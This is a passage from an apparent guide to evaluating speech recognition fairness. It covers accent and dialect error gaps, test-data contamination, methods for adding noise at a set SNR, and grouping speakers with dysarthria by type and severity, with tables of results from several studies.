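The researchers class the first three varieties as marginalised and the last two as non-marginalised, but the two groups have almost the same average WER (16.5% and 15.8%). Speaking speed explains the differences in WER better than this grouping does. The three slowest speakers had the three lowest error rates, the fastest speaker had the highest, and the correlation between sound length and WER across the ten men is −0.78.

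Speaking speed doesn't explain all the differences in WER. The two Estuary speakers talked at nearly the same rate, but one had almost twice the other's WER, and he also used more accent features. In the London and General Northern pairs, the speaker with the higher WER also used more accent features, though the northern man who did so also spoke much faster. All three pairs would point this way by chance one time in eight, so the pattern is only suggestive. The density of accent features also didn't predict errors across varieties, since the West Yorkshire men used many accent features and had the lowest error rates.

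Testers can learn from this study that speech rate is easy to measure and worth recording for every speaker, and that two speakers are far too few to represent an accent. Density takes more work to measure, because trained people have to code the recordings against a list of features.

### How one sound pattern causes errors

The Southern Vowel Shift is a set of linked vowel changes in the American South. The vowel in "ride" loses its second half, so the word sounds something like "rahd", and the vowel in "bait" moves towards the one in "bite". A recogniser trained mostly on other accents may therefore write "bite" when a speaker from Tennessee says "bait". The mistake will recur in every word with that vowel unless the surrounding words rule it out.

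*Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, the Linguistic Society of America's announcement of a December 2026 webinar, describes a study by Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025). The study compared how well a speech recogniser handled people reading aloud in eastern Tennessee, which is in Southern Appalachia, and in central Pennsylvania, which is in Appalachia but outside the South. The recogniser identified vowels less accurately in the Tennessee speech, and half of the errors there came from the Southern Vowel Shift. In one distinctively Appalachian part of the shift, speakers drop the second half of the long "i" before consonants such as "s" and "t", so that "rice" becomes "rahss". A spot-check of a newer system suggested that the errors persist. In a later exploratory analysis, speakers who said they adjust or suppress their accent were still misrecognised, largely because of the vowel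 shift. Lai suggests that people can change the words and features they notice but have little conscious control over their vowels. If so, telling users to speak more clearly won't help much.

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, looked for such patterns in Washington State. Their 16 speakers were all long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, with two men and two women from each of four ethnic groups. Each speaker read a list of words inside the frame "write … today". The researchers ran the recordings through four commercial systems as they stood in 2022:

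| System | African American | White | Chicano | Yakama (Native American) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

White speakers had the lowest WER in every system, though they tied with African American speakers in IBM's. Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems, but IBM's system had no gap between these two groups.

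The researchers also marked eleven sound features and checked which ones coincided with errors. The clearest links for African American speakers were with two vowel patterns: keeping the vowels of "cot" and "caught" apart, which many people in the region no longer do, and pronouncing "pen" like "pin". The researchers conclude that such pronunciation differences drive the gaps, but their counts are too small to show that. Apple's system made 1,854 errors on the African American speakers' recordings, and the three features in the published counts coincided with 13 of them, less than 1%. The study gives believable examples, such as "caught" transcribed as "cot", but leaves open how much of the gap these vowels explain.

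### Group labels or speech features

Some of these results are an argument against using demographic labels at all. A recogniser receives only sound, and a label such as "Black" or "Scottish" can be a poor proxy for how a person sounds. Koenecke and colleagues would have found almost no racial gap if all their Black speakers had come from Rochester, and a larger gap than they did if all had come from Princeville. Developers also learn little from a label, whereas they can use a description such as "loses the second half of the vowel in 'rice'" to decide what speech to collect.

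The argument for group labels is that employers, customers and software all treat people as members of groups. Prinos and colleagues note that US law allows an employer to fire someone whose accent seriously interferes with their work. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that recognition errors made African American users feel marked as outsiders. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that mistakes in automatic subtitles lowered ratings of the speaker and of what they said. If a system makes more mistakes with one group's speech, that group's ratings will be lowered more often. *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) argues that a statistical practice can be defensible on average and still be wrongful discrimination when it shows disrespect to people who speak a different dialect.

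Comparing labelled groups can also catch problems that nobody expected, whereas phoneticians can only count the features on their list. For example, Whisper large-v3 repeated phrases when transcribing Indian-accented speech, an error that no list of vowels would have predicted.

A test can use both approaches, because they serve different purposes. The groups should be the ones named in the claim, so a claim about Scottish callers needs a result for Scottish callers. Within each group, the tester can record region, first language, proficiency and speech rate, and measure dialect density on a sample of clips. Readers can then see what kind of Scottish speakers took part, and the developer can see which sounds cause errors. In *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, Markl and Lai recommend a similar combination of results for each speaker group and a close reading of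 the errors.

How a report handles very small groups and what it calls the comparison group also affect the results. Herron and colleagues suggest that it can make sense to merge very small groups into an "other" category, though they accept that this hides the people in it. A merged figure can't support a floor claim for any of the groups inside it. For the comparison group, more than a quarter of the papers that Prinos and colleagues read treated accent as something that some people don't have. A report that names its baseline accent, for example as southern British English, lets readers judge whether it is the right comparison for them.

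### What the speakers should say

Having speakers read aloud is convenient because the tester knows the correct words in advance and every speaker supplies the same number of them. But people often speak more carefully when reading aloud than in conversation. Scott and colleagues warn that their word lists may understate the errors in conversation, where regional features are more frequent and more variable.

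The material can matter as much as the accent. In Roll and Graham's tests of Canary-1B, the word error rate (WER) for non-native English speakers ranged from 4.0% on the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same short paragraph, to 16.7% on recordings from an online practice platform for learners. The learners may also have been less proficient, so the material may not explain all of the difference. Either way, WERs for different accents aren't comparable if they come from different collections.

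The tester also has to decide whether everyone should say the same words. Herron and colleagues explain that the right choice depends on the question. A shared script isolates pronunciation, but it leaves out part of the problem if groups use different words and grammar in real life. For example, someone who would normally say "he a pastor" will read "he's a pastor" if that is in the script, so the test will miss cases where the software changes their wording to the standard form.

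Koenecke and colleagues used natural interviews and then checked whether wording could explain the gap between Black and white speakers. They reconstructed each system's vocabulary from its transcripts and found that it contained 98% to 99% of the words each group spoke. They also measured perplexity, which is roughly how many next words a language model (a program that predicts text) rates as plausible at each point. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' words and 55 for the white speakers' words, so the Black speakers' sentences should have been easier to guess. Some dialect grammar was much harder to predict (305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor"), but the Black speakers also used fewer different words, which makes text more predictable. Finally, the gap was just as large on short phrases that Black and white speakers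 had both happened to say, so the researchers concluded that most of the problem lay in how the systems processed the sound.

A tester who can record new speech doesn't have to rely on such coincidences. Each person can read a short shared script, then speak freely for a few minutes on a task the system is meant to handle, such as explaining a problem with a bank card. If a gap between accent groups appears in both parts, pronunciation is a likely cause. If it appears only in the free speech, the tester should look at grammar, vocabulary and speed.

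It helps to check what speakers in an existing dataset were asked to do. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Fair-Speech, had speakers respond to prompts with voice commands they worded themselves, so differences in wording may explain part of the dataset's gaps between groups. Ginjala and colleagues, however, describe everyone in Fair-Speech as reading the same sentences.

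### Do stronger language models widen accent gaps?

Many recognisers now combine the audio with a language model's estimates of which words are likely. Since these models are trained mostly on standard written English, they might cause recognisers to transcribe unusual speech as standard sentences. Ginjala and colleagues tested this in April 2026 by comparing nine systems of three types. They measured the gap between groups by dividing the WER of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group.

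| Type of system | Overall WER, Common Voice | Accent ratio, Common Voice | Overall WER, Fair-Speech | Ethnicity ratio, Fair-Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model (Wav2Vec2) | 22.7% | 2.1 | 32.2% | 1.6 |
| Language patterns learned from transcripts (three sizes of Whisper) | 11.0–16.6% | 3.2–5.3 | 7.8–11.5% | 3.1–4.0 |
| Large language model trained separately on text (five systems) | 7.7–10.9% | 1.8–3.7 | 4.7–9.0% | 2.3–3.7 |

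The five systems with a full language model mostly had smaller ratios than Whisper, and the researchers conclude that such models don't amplify racial bias, but the result depends on the measure. Whisper was most accurate for Asian American speakers, not White speakers. Whisper large-v3 had almost no gap between Black and White speakers, while the five systems had gaps of about 3.5 to 8 points. Most of the five were more accurate than large-v3 for White speakers but not for Black speakers. The nine systems also had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model.

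Ratios also tend to grow as systems improve, because the best group's WER approaches zero. Roll and Graham report that the relative gap between native and non-native speakers widened as models got better. On the Speech Accent Archive, the smallest Whisper model had a WER of 3.6% for native speakers and 11.9% for non-native speakers, compared with 0.9% and 4.2% for the large model. The ratio rose from 3.3 to 4.7, even though the large model was much more accurate for non-native speakers and the gap fell from 8.3 to 3.3 percentage points.

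Ginjala and colleagues suspect that accent gaps depend on how much a system compresses the audio before the language model receives it. Among three systems of about two billion parameters, the accent ratio was 1.8 with low compression, 2.0 with medium and 3.3 with high. For ethnicity, however, the high-compression system had a lower ratio than the low-compression one. With this mixed result from only three systems, the explanation remains a hypothesis.

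Some of the accent results are also very uncertain. Whisper large-v3 has a WER of 19.0% on Indian accents, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data) of 9.5% to 43.5%. The interval is wide because a few runaway transcripts contribute many of the errors. It includes the medium model's WER of 13.2%, so the evidence that the larger model is worse for Indian speakers overall is weaker than it appears from the two averages.

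### Test speech in the training data

A system may do well on a public test because its training data included the test recordings or others from the same source. Wav2Vec2, which was trained to transcribe speech using LibriSpeech audiobooks, has a word error rate (WER) of 1.8% on LibriSpeech's test recordings and 32.2% on Fair-Speech.

When a speech recogniser includes a language model, the text of test sentences can leak into its training data even if the recordings do not. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. It contained the source books for 6,873 of the 11,126 sentences in LibriSpeech's evaluation sets, and the source Wikipedia articles for 10,388 of the 32,796 English sentences in Common Voice's. They then trained pairs of language models from scratch,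 adding books from LibriSpeech's evaluation sets to the training text of one model in each pair. They built recognisers with these models.

The recognisers with a contaminated language model gave the leaked sentences higher probabilities, but their error rates hardly changed. In the version without punctuation, the average WER fell by about 0.2 points on leaked sentences and 0.3 points on the others, so there is no sign that the leak helped. Contamination of this kind may therefore distort an overall score only slightly. Its effect on accent gaps is less clear, because Tseng and colleagues didn't test accents. A language model affects the transcript most when the sound is ambiguous, and an unfamiliar accent makes more sounds ambiguous. A model trained on the test sentences could then hide accent errors that would show up on new sentences.

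Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that their systems may have been trained on the Common Voice sentences, but they give two reasons for thinking it didn't matter. First, the gap between Black and White speakers persisted, although leaked text should have helped everyone equally. But that gap was measured on Fair-Speech, while the possible leak involves Common Voice and LibriSpeech. Second, the newer systems kept their lead when up to 30% of the audio was blanked out. But a system that had memorised a sentence could use the remaining audio to fill in the missing parts, so this doesn't rule out contamination either.

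Testers can sometimes check for leaked text directly. *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a three-choice quiz in which one option is the original test sentence and another is a paraphrase. A model that has never seen the test should almost never pick the original, so frequent correct picks suggest contamination. The order of the options can sway a model's answer, so it helps to shuffle them. The quiz only works if testers can ask the language model text questions, which most commercial transcription services don't allow.

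New recordings of unpublished text are a safer choice. A well-known script, such as the paragraph in the Speech Accent Archive, isn't safe even when new speakers read it. Testers who send recordings to a commercial service should also check whether the company trains on customers' audio, because the next version of the system may have been trained on the test recordings.

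## Setting the noise conditions

Testers usually create noisy conditions by adding recorded noise to clean speech. They have to choose the type and strength of the noise, and judge how far to trust a result when the speaker never heard the noise.

### Calculating and setting the SNR

Testers calculate the SNR from the power of the speech and the power of the noise, on a logarithmic scale:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

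A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, and its power is the average of their squares. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at 10 dB it has ten times, and at 0 dB the two are equal. At −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech.

To reach a chosen SNR, the tester leaves the speech alone, multiplies every noise sample by the factor below, and adds the result to the speech:

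factor = √(speech power / (noise power × 10^(SNR/10)))

The formula has a square root because doubling every sample quadruples the power. Suppose the speech power is 0.01, the noise power is 0.04 and the target is 10 dB. Then 10^(10/10) is 10, and the scaling factor is √(0.01 / 0.4), or about 0.158. The scaled noise has a power of 0.001, a tenth of the speech power, which gives an SNR of 10 dB. Without scaling, the SNR would have been about −6 dB.

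The formula can still give some groups an easier test than others. If the tester measures speech power over the whole recording, pauses lower the average. For someone who is silent half the time, the measured power is half the power of their actual speech, so the tester adds too little noise and the SNR while they are talking is 3 dB higher than the target. People with aphasia often pause to look for words, so a test with this mistake would understate the recognizer's error rate on their speech. Measuring power only where there is speech avoids the problem.

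Noise already in the recording causes the opposite error. If a volunteer's recording has a background hum 15 dB below the speech, mixing in more noise at a nominal SNR of 20 dB gives a true SNR of about 14 dB. If one group recorded on worse microphones or in noisier homes, the recognizer will look less robust to noise for that group than it is.

### Loudness is not SNR

A sound-level reading for a room doesn't give the SNR, because people adjust their voices to their surroundings. *The Third 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2016) describes a competition for which 12 US English speakers read newspaper sentences into a tablet on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside busy streets. The buses were clearly the quietest setting, but the SNR there was no better. Barker, Marxer and colleagues suggest that people spoke softly on the bus,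 where other passengers sat close by, and raised their voices in the street. They add that noise leaking into the headset microphone may also have made their SNR estimates less accurate.

The same recordings show why SNR isn't a complete measure of difficulty. Bus and street noise is mostly low-pitched, and much of it lies below the frequencies that matter most for understanding speech. The bus and the street had worse plain SNRs than the café and the pedestrian area, but the four settings were much closer together when the researchers weighted the frequencies by how well people hear them. Traffic at 5 dB SNR is therefore not necessarily as hard as café chatter at 5 dB.

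Even in a soundproof booth, the typical speech level of the 12 speakers varied by almost 10 dB. The tester can remove such differences by setting the same SNR for everyone, which helps to isolate the effect of pronunciation, or keep them by adding the same amount of noise for everyone. With equal noise, a soft-spoken person gets a lower SNR, as they would in a real café. Parkinson's disease often makes the voice quieter, so equal SNRs would hide part of the difficulty that people with Parkinson's face. But adding equal noise only makes sense if every speaker was recorded at the same distance with the same microphone settings, which rules out most recordings that people make at home on their phones.

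### Noise type, echo, distance and phone lines

Noise types differ a lot in their effect. Ayllon and colleagues tested about 40 systems on English clips from online videos. The median WER was 20.5% on clips with background noise such as traffic or crowd chatter and 4.8% on clips with background music. CrisperWhisper's WER was 57.2% on noise and 7.3% on music. They attribute the difference to chatter, which is hard to filter out because it is speech. However, they didn't set the SNR, so the noisy clips may also have had louder backgrounds.

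*Mind the Accent Gap*, the study of British accents by the bank NatWest, compared more conditions. The researchers recorded 90 people asking questions about their finances, then altered the recordings in five ways:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 6.0% |
| Echo | Added room echo that takes 0.3 to 0.8 seconds to die away | 9.8% |
| Noise | Added noise, music or chatter at 20 to −5 dB | 11.8% |
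| Telephone | Narrowed and compressed the sound, as phone lines do | 12.9% |
| Overlap | Added competing voices at 20 to 5 dB | 20.0% |
| Combined | Imitated particular devices and compression, with quieter speech | 28.6% |

Competing voices raised WER much more than general noise did, even though the general noise went down to a lower SNR. A voice assistant for a family kitchen therefore needs a test with other people talking, because a test with traffic alone would probably underestimate its WER. A phone service needs the telephone condition even if its callers are all in quiet rooms.

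To add echo, testers use a room impulse response, which is a recording of how a room responds to a very short sound such as a click. Software combines it with clean speech to make the speech sound as if someone had spoken it in that room. Echo matters more as the microphone moves farther away, because less of the voice reaches it directly. Distance also lowers the SNR. In open space, each doubling of the distance takes about 6 dB off the voice, while the background noise stays about the same. Moving a phone from 25 cm to 2 m from the mouth doubles the distance three times, so an SNR of 20 dB would fall to about 2 dB.

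The order of the steps matters when a test combines several conditions. A real phone picks up the voice, its echo and the background noise together, then compresses everything. A simulation should therefore add echo to the speech, mix in the noise, and then compress the mixture. If the tester compresses the speech before adding the noise, the noise will sound clearer than it would on a phone line.

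### How many noise levels to test

An error curve plots WER against SNR. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) tested Whisper on Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia, at SNRs from 20 to −20 dB in steps of 5 dB, and on clean speech. The table shows some of the Javanese results for the smallest Whisper model, which the researchers trained in two versions, one on clean speech and one on noisy speech.

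| SNR | Trained on clean speech | Trained on noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.4% | 65.1% |
| 20 dB | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| 10 dB | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| 5 dB | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| 0 dB | 101.5% | 90.9% |
| −10 dB | 148.9% | 108.6% |
| −20 dB | 121.8% | 108.6% |

The curves cross between 10 and 5 dB, so a test at 20 dB alone would favour the version trained on clean speech, while a test at 0 dB alone would favour the other. Levels below 0 dB add little because both versions are already useless. The WER of the version trained on clean speech even improves between −10 and −20 dB, probably because the model invents fewer words when it can barely detect speech.

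Testing at only two signal-to-noise ratios gives a straight line, which can't show where errors start to climb. For most uses, clean speech plus ratios of 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 dB is enough, and testers can add lower ratios for places such as factories or bars. In very hard conditions, it helps to know how well people do, because a high WER isn't a sign of a poor recogniser if people can't understand the recording either. *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* reports that Whisper matched or beat human listeners on second-language speech in noise.

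### Mixed noise and real noisy recordings

Mixing gives the tester control, but it can miss things that happen in real places. The competition that Barker and colleagues describe allows a direct comparison of mixed and real recordings. *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches in robust speech* (Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) describes how the organisers made an artificial version of each real test recording. The same person read the same sentence in a soundproof booth, and the organisers added the noise from the real recording at the same SNR.

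For four of the speakers, the competition's standard recogniser had a WER of 16.1% on the real recordings and 14.3% on the mixed ones. For another four, the WERs were 33.4% and 21.5%. Vincent and colleagues say the larger gap was mostly because the second four spoke less intelligibly in the noisy places than in the booth, while the first four were about equally intelligible in both. Today's recognisers make far fewer errors, but the same problem could affect a current test because its cause lay in the speakers.

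Mixed recordings were more useful for comparing methods than for predicting actual error rates. Most of the competitors' techniques reduced errors by similar amounts on real and mixed recordings. The exception was a type of beamforming, which combines several microphones to favour sound from the speaker's direction. It cut WER from 18.7% to 10.8% on mixed recordings but only to 18.2% on real ones. The mixed recordings left out the reflections of a voice off nearby surfaces, which interfered with this method in real rooms. Testers of smart speakers and other devices with several microphones should therefore be especially careful with simulated sound.

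Simulated echo can be quite accurate when the tester measures the actual room. For *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017), four people read sentences at various positions in an apartment and again in a studio. The researchers measured the impulse response for each position and used it to add echo to the studio recordings. Across six combinations of recogniser and microphone processing, WER was 1.0 to 2.5 points higher on the simulated recordings than on the real ones. The main difficulty was echo rather than noise, so the speakers had less reason to change how they spoke.

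#### The Lombard effect

People involuntarily change their voices in noise, including their pitch and loudness. Mixing noise into speech recorded in a quiet room leaves out this Lombard effect. *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2019) reviews earlier experiments in which recognisers trained on ordinary speech mixed with noise did significantly worse on Lombard speech in noise. Recognisers trained on Lombard speech did better on it than recognisers trained and tested on ordinary speech in noise. This suggests that recognisers do worse on Lombard speech because it was missing from their training, not because it is harder in itself. Current systems are trained on far more varied audio, so the effect on them may be smaller.

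Testers can capture the Lombard effect and still control the SNR. *Deep Speech* (2014), which presents an early neural speech recogniser, describes playing loud noise through headphones worn by the speakers while recording them. The microphone picks up the speakers' response to the noise but not the noise itself, so the tester can then mix in noise at any level. If each person reads one set of sentences in quiet and a matching set with headphone noise, the tester can also see whether the effect differs between groups. It may well differ, since some people with dysarthria can't raise their voices much.

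#### Collections of real noisy speech

*NOTSOFAR-1 Challenge* (2024) describes a Microsoft collection of 315 real meetings, about six minutes each, in 30 conference rooms. According to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), up to seven devices recorded each meeting at once, so a tester can compare microphones on the same speech. But the meetings involve only 35 speakers, too few to divide into several accent groups.

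*FFASR* (2026), a benchmark for speech recorded at a distance, argues that recordings of real meetings and dinner parties are excellent overall tests but poor for isolating one factor. If a system does badly on a dinner party recording, the cause could be distance, echo, interruptions or several people talking at once.

Another option is to sort existing recordings by how noisy they already are. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) used a model to estimate the noise in each recording, grouped the recordings by noise level and plotted the average error in each group. The noise is real and the method needs no new recordings, but the speakers differ between levels. If speakers with a strong accent have noisier recordings, the plot will mix the effects of accent and noise.

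A sensible plan is to use mixed noise for the main comparison between groups, and to check the results on a smaller set of real recordings with speakers from every group. If the gap between groups is much larger in the real recordings, the mixed-noise results shouldn't be used to support a claim about real places.

### Testing every speaker at every level

Every speaker should be tested in every noise condition. Otherwise, a difference between quiet and noisy results could come from different people or different sentences. *REMORA* (2026), a voice-operated memory assistant, had a WER of 9.3% at 10 dB and 10.6% at 5 dB, but the first figure comes from 1,288 of 2,620 audiobook recordings and the second from only 672. If the 672 were easier than average, the real effect of the extra noise was larger than this 1.3-point rise.

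When noise is mixed into existing recordings, testing every speaker at every noise level takes only extra computer time. Each speaker should also get the same noise clips, or at least equal numbers of clips from the same pool, because two recordings of a café can differ considerably. Testing 20 speakers at six levels gives six results per person, but the sample size is still 20.

#### Reading an interaction

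An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, such as noise harming one group more than another. Whether there is one can depend on how the tester measures it. Take this invented example:

| | Quiet | Noisy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% | 10% | 5 points, or double |
| Group B | 15% | 30% | 15 points, or double |
| Gap between groups | 10 points | 20 points | |

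Noise doubles the WER of both groups, from 5% to 10% for group A and from 15% to 30% for group B. The ratio between the groups stays at 3, but the gap grows from 10 to 20 points. The increase in points measures the extra correction work for users, which is 15 more errors per hundred words for group B and 5 for group A. From the unchanged ratio, a developer can see that noise may not be a special problem for group B, whose extra errors could follow from its higher starting rate. Conversely, if group A went from 5% to 15% and group B from 15% to 25%, the gap would stay at 10 points while the ratio fell from 3 to 1.7. A report should therefore give both measures, along with the four original WERs.

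An error curve for each group allows a third comparison, in decibels. Suppose group A reaches a WER of 15% at 3 dB and group B reaches it at 12 dB. Group B then needs a background 9 dB quieter to reach the same WER, which is easier to picture than a gap in percentage points.

#### Experiments that cross noise with accent or impairment

Few recent experiments report results for each group at each noise level. Ginjala and colleagues did so on Common Voice and found that noise raised the WER of Qwen3-ASR 1.7B for Indian accents but not for Canadian ones. The gap between the two accents grew from 3.2 to 7.4 percentage points, and the ratio of their WERs rose from 1.7 to 2.9.

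Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *PAREDA*, recorded three people discussing research papers, one each with an Australian, an Indian and a Northern Chinese accent. They tested three systems on the original recordings and again after adding white noise, a steady hiss:

| System | Australian | Indian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 18.2% → 22.5% | 9.6% → 14.7% | 15.0% → 21.1% |
| Phi-4 | 8.6% → 14.1% | 9.0% → 11.0% | 8.6% → 15.0% |
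| CrisperWhisper | 5.1% → 10.9% | 4.1% → 9.5% | 4.4% → 27.7% |

CrisperWhisper did almost equally well for all three people in quiet, but in noise its WER for the Chinese speaker was more than twice that for either of the others. A test in quiet alone would have missed this difference. Because there was only one speaker per accent, the difference could come from the accent or from that person's voice. The results in quiet also overstate CrisperWhisper's accuracy, because the researchers made the reference transcripts by correcting its output. Jin and colleagues give the noise level as "-10dB" without saying what it is relative to. An SNR of -10 dB would mean the noise had ten times the power of the speech, and error rates this low would then be surprising, so the noise was probably 10 dB weaker than the speech or than some fixed level.

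*Mind the Accent Gap* has a much larger sample and put every recording through all six conditions, but it publishes the WER for each accent only as an average over the conditions, and for each condition only as an average over the accents. The high WER for Scottish speakers when Qwen3-ASR processed audio in chunks could therefore come from very poor performance in one condition or moderately poor performance in all six. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested recognisers under 114 difficult conditions in *Speech Robust Bench* and found noticeable differences in robustness between English and Spanish speakers and between men and women.

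There is even less evidence for speech impairment. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that tested people with and without impaired speech at several noise levels. A company that claims its system is robust to noise for people with dysarthria will probably have to run that test itself.

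## Grouping speakers by type and severity of speech impairment

"Impaired speech" is too broad to treat as a single group. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial services on eight people with dysarthria. OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate (WER) of about 2% on sentences from people with mild dysarthria and 53% on those from people with severe dysarthria. Its WER over all 732 sentences works out at 27%, which is far from the result for either group and doesn't match the WER for any of the eight people.

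### Cause, type and severity

The cause of a speech impairment is an illness or injury, such as Parkinson's disease or a stroke. The type is the speech problem itself, such as dysarthria, aphasia or stuttering. One cause can lead to several types. For example, a stroke can leave someone with dysarthria, aphasia or both.

Each type of impairment poses a different problem for speech recognition software. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical speech of people with Parkinson's disease as low in energy and flat in pitch, with weakly formed sounds and a voice that is often breathy or whispered. Software may miss some of those words. When a person who stutters repeats the first sound of a word, the software may write several words instead of one. A person with aphasia may pronounce every word clearly but choose the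 wrong one, or pause for a long time to find the right one.

The cause of the impairment also affects how long a test result stays valid. Alsayegh and Masood note that speech tends to be fairly stable in cerebral palsy but to get worse over time in ALS. A system that works for someone with ALS may not work for them a few months later.

A diagnosis doesn't show whether someone's speech is impaired, though. *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 61 collections of recordings in 17 languages, and about half of the collections include people with dysarthria. In an Italian collection, 21 of the 102 people with ALS had no measurable speech impairment. Putting all 102 in a "dysarthria" group would overstate how well a recogniser works for people who have dysarthria.

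A sensible approach is to group speakers by type and severity of impairment, and to record the cause for every speaker. To support a claim that names a cause, such as "works for people with Parkinson's", testers need results for that cause at each level of severity. Five causes and three levels make 15 groups, so most testers will have to choose the few that matter to their users.

### How clinicians rate severity

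Most commonly, an expert listens to the speech and scores it. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (Jia, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes this method in the Speech Accessibility Project, a University of Illinois programme that collects recordings of people with speech disabilities. Certified speech-language pathologists (speech therapists) rate recordings on separate 7-point scales for qualities such as harsh voice, inappropriate silences, naturalness and intelligibility. A higher score means a more severe problem.

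Intelligibility is how much of the speech a listener understands. Testers can measure it directly by asking listeners to write down what they hear and calculating the share of words they get right. Other instruments measure things other than intelligibility, including questionnaires that patients fill in and the speech item in a general examination for Parkinson's disease.

Muller and colleagues found severity labels in only 15 of their 61 collections. The labels came from five kinds of clinical instrument and from software that estimated severity automatically. Even the collections that measured intelligibility did it differently. One used a 7-point clinicians' scale, another a 5-point listeners' scale and a third bands of percentages. Scores from different instruments can't be converted into each other without a group of speakers rated on several scales, which Muller and colleagues didn't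 have. One study's "moderate" may therefore be another's "severe", so a report should name its scale and the cut-off for each level.

The labels also have some weaknesses as a basis for strata:

- Raters may disagree. At least two clinicians should rate the same sample of recordings independently, and the report should say how well they agreed. A simple agreement rate can mislead if most speakers are mild. If each of two clinicians labelled a random 90% of recordings "mild" and the rest "severe", they would agree on 82% of them by chance. Weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and counts near misses as partial agreement, avoids this problem.
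- Severe speech is scarce. In the Speech Accessibility Project's data, the intelligibility ratings are heavily concentrated at the mildest level, so a random sample of speakers would include few severe cases.
- Many speakers have no rating. Muller and colleagues had ratings for only 188 of the project's 1,236 speakers. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) used a rated subset of the project's recordings that had no speakers who had had a stroke.
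- Severity changes with fatigue, medication and the course of the disease. Clinicians should rate the recordings used in the test, because a note from last year's appointment may be out of date.

Software can't yet reliably supply missing severity ratings. Jia and colleagues trained models to predict the project's intelligibility ratings. One model's predictions had a linear correlation of 0.75 with the clinicians' scores but a rank correlation of only 0.43, probably because it recognised the few clearly severe recordings but couldn't order the many mild ones. Automatic labels can also make a test circular. If the software that assigns severity works much like the recogniser being tested, it may rate speech as severely impaired simply because that kind of software can't process it.

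### Eight services and eight speakers

Alsayegh and Masood used TORGO, a public collection of North American English speech. Five of its speakers with dysarthria have cerebral palsy and three have ALS. The collection's own labels class two of them as mild, two as moderate and four as severe, and no standard clinical test supports those labels. The researchers used recordings from head-mounted microphones and left out anything shorter than three words. They ran the recordings through each service on 17 and 18 September 2025, with default settings:

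| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
| Whisper | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

Most services were about as accurate on mild dysarthria as they usually are on typical speech, but every service had a WER above 51% on severe dysarthria. GPT-4o had the lowest WER for mild dysarthria but came third for severe dysarthria, behind AssemblyAI and Whisper. Deepgram's medical version was no better than its standard one for people with moderate dysarthria.

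These figures are averages over sentences, with each sentence's WER capped at 100%. Without the cap, a single transcript could have dominated the results, because Gemini 2.5 Flash once wrote about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence. For severe dysarthria, about 10% of transcripts across the eight services were perfect and 28% were at the cap, so an average WER of 60% doesn't mean that a service will get four words in ten right in every sentence.

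Results also differed widely between speakers with the same label. The table gives each speaker's WER for the best service, the worst service and the average of all eight. F and M in the speaker codes stand for female and male.

| Speaker | Label | Sentences | Best service | Worst service | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M03 | Mild | 95 | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| F04 | Mild | 100 | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| F03 | Moderate | 138 | 11% | 26% | 16% |
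| M05 | Moderate | 115 | 23% | 39% | 31% |
| M02 | Severe | 91 | 36% | 58% | 49% |
| F01 | Severe | 20 | 48% | 73% | 59% |
| M01 | Severe | 89 | 49% | 65% | 60% |
| M04 | Severe | 84 | 65% | 87% | 78% |

The WERs of the two speakers labelled moderate are 15 points apart, and those of the speakers labelled severe span 28 points. The order of the groups is very clear, but a buyer can't predict an individual's WER from the label. The speakers also didn't all read the same sentences, which may explain some of the differences between them.

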